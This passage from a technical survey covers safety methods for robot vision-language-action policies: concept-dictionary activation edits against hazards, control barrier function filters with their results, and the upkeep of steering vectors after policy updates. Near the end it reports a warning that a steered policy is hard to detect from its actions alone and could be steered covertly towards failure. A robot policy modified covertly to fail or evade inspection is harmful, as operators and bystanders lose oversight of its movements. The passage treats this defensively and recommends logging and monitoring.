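4. If s exceeds a threshold, normally 0.85, it reduces the eight riskiest coefficients by 60% to get z′. The edited activation is h′ = h + D(z′ − z).

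Suppose "gasoline" has a harmfulness of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.8, and "stove" has 0.4 and 0.5. The score is 0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92, so the method lowers the coefficients to 0.32 and 0.20.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Libero-Harm, which adds hazards such as gasoline and poison to LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | Defence | Success of dangerous instructions | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
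| OpenVLA | None | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| | Safety prompt | 41.2% | 67.4% |
| | Concept dictionary | 7.8% | 75.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 86.3% | 79.4% |
| | Safety prompt | 44.5% | 69.2% |
| | Concept dictionary | 9.1% | 76.9% |

These reductions are large, and performance on ordinary tasks drops only slightly. However, the size of the reduction depends on which benchmark the dictionary was built for. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, a dictionary built for Libero-Harm cut the success rate of dangerous instructions from 73.4% to 10.9%, while one built for another benchmark cut it only to 27.6%.

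It is unclear why the direction of greatest variation should represent the concept, because finding it normally involves subtracting the mean, which would remove what all the gasoline sentences have in common. But Wen and colleagues report that suppressing one concept mainly affects tasks with the matching hazard, so the directions evidently carry some of the right information. The score also doesn't reflect how concepts relate to each other. One sentence used to build the dictionary is an instruction to move a gasoline can away from a heater, and it contains much the same concepts as an instruction to put the can on the heater.

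The method covers only hazards that someone can name in advance. Wen and colleagues state that it does not handle unstable low-level control, perception errors or unexpected physical contact. For example, it could weaken the concept "knife", but it cannot stop a robot from swinging a permitted knife too fast.

Limits on activations do not bound the robot's movement, whereas a filter on the finished action can, if it has an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings. One common kind uses a control barrier function. In a simple case, let m be the distance between the hand and an obstacle. The filter requires

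dm/dt ≥ −κm

and chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's own. With κ = 2 per second, a hand 10 centimetres away may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second. At 2 centimetres, the limit is 4 centimetres per second. This resembles the smallest sufficient correction of Buurmeijer and colleagues, but the constraint applies to the movement instead of a probe's prediction.

Stopping a collision can still ruin the task. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, placed an obstacle on the direct path in two tasks and trained policies on different demonstrations, using the same number for each. They ran π0.5 20 times per condition on a real arm. These are the shares of rollouts that completed the task without a collision:

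| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge into basket | Close drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around an obstacle | Yes | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision, but a robot trained on ordinary demonstrations almost never finished its task. Huang and colleagues attribute this to corrections that pushed the arm into situations missing from its training data. More varied demonstrations solved much of this problem, but the filter was still needed to prevent collisions. Without it, policies trained on the two more varied sets avoided collisions in only 80% and 65% of sponge rollouts, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

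When all 20 of 20 rollouts are safe, the Wilson interval for the safety rate is 84% to 100%. The combined results for both policies and tasks are stronger evidence, since all 240 filtered rollouts with familiar obstacles avoided collisions. The filter also protects only against collisions it models. Huang and colleagues represented only the hand and the obstacle, so their constraint would not stop the robot's elbow from hitting something.

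Steering and the corrections from such a filter could both lead the robot into unfamiliar situations. If the steering keeps pushing the robot towards an obstacle, the filter will keep pushing it back. Experiments should therefore test the two together, even if each works alone. Retraining the policy on more varied demonstrations may help, but steering was meant to avoid retraining.

### Keeping a steered robot in service

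Unlike choosing the starting noise, activation steering requires access to the running network. A customer who receives only actions from a company's server therefore can't use activation steering unless the company offers it.

Updating the policy can also make an old edit unsuitable. Miao and colleagues collect 15 rollouts per task for every combination of model, checkpoint and benchmark, so refitting ten tasks takes 150 rollouts before testing begins. Computing each conceptor takes less than a second for π0.5. They use properties of the fitted conceptors to narrow the choice of layer and aperture. This leaves 7 to 18 configurations to evaluate instead of 120 to 240, and achieves 92% to 93% of the best configuration's success rate.

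A conceptor built for one policy can't simply be reused in another. The one for π0.5's action expert works on activations of 1,024 numbers, while GR00T N1.5's action network uses 1,536. Even when the sizes match, fine-tuning can change what the directions represent. A vector can still work with a new camera, as it did in the navigation trials with a fisheye lens, but the policy's weights stayed the same in those trials.

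A quick first check after a policy update is to run the same recorded observations through the old and new policies, compute the steering vector for each, and compare the directions. If they differ greatly, the vector needs refitting. If they agree, the team still needs rollouts to check the size and sign of the effect. Failure probes need similar checks. VLA-TuG retrains in 6.8 seconds, but the rollouts it trains on have to come from the new policy.

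Miao and colleagues warn that a steered policy is hard to distinguish from an unmodified one by its actions alone, and that someone could use the same method to steer a robot towards failure. They recommend logging every conceptor as part of the policy's specification and monitoring the robot's outputs. A useful log would also record the version of the weights, the layer, the strength and, for triggered steering, the score that switched it on.

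The robot could also compute an unsteered action from the same image and random noise, much as in the speed test of Häon and colleagues, and store it beside the steered one. This could nearly double the computation, so an operator might do it only for a sample of calls or after an alarm. If an accident happened during one of those calls, investigators could see how much the edit had changed the command at that moment, but not what an unsteered robot would have done next.
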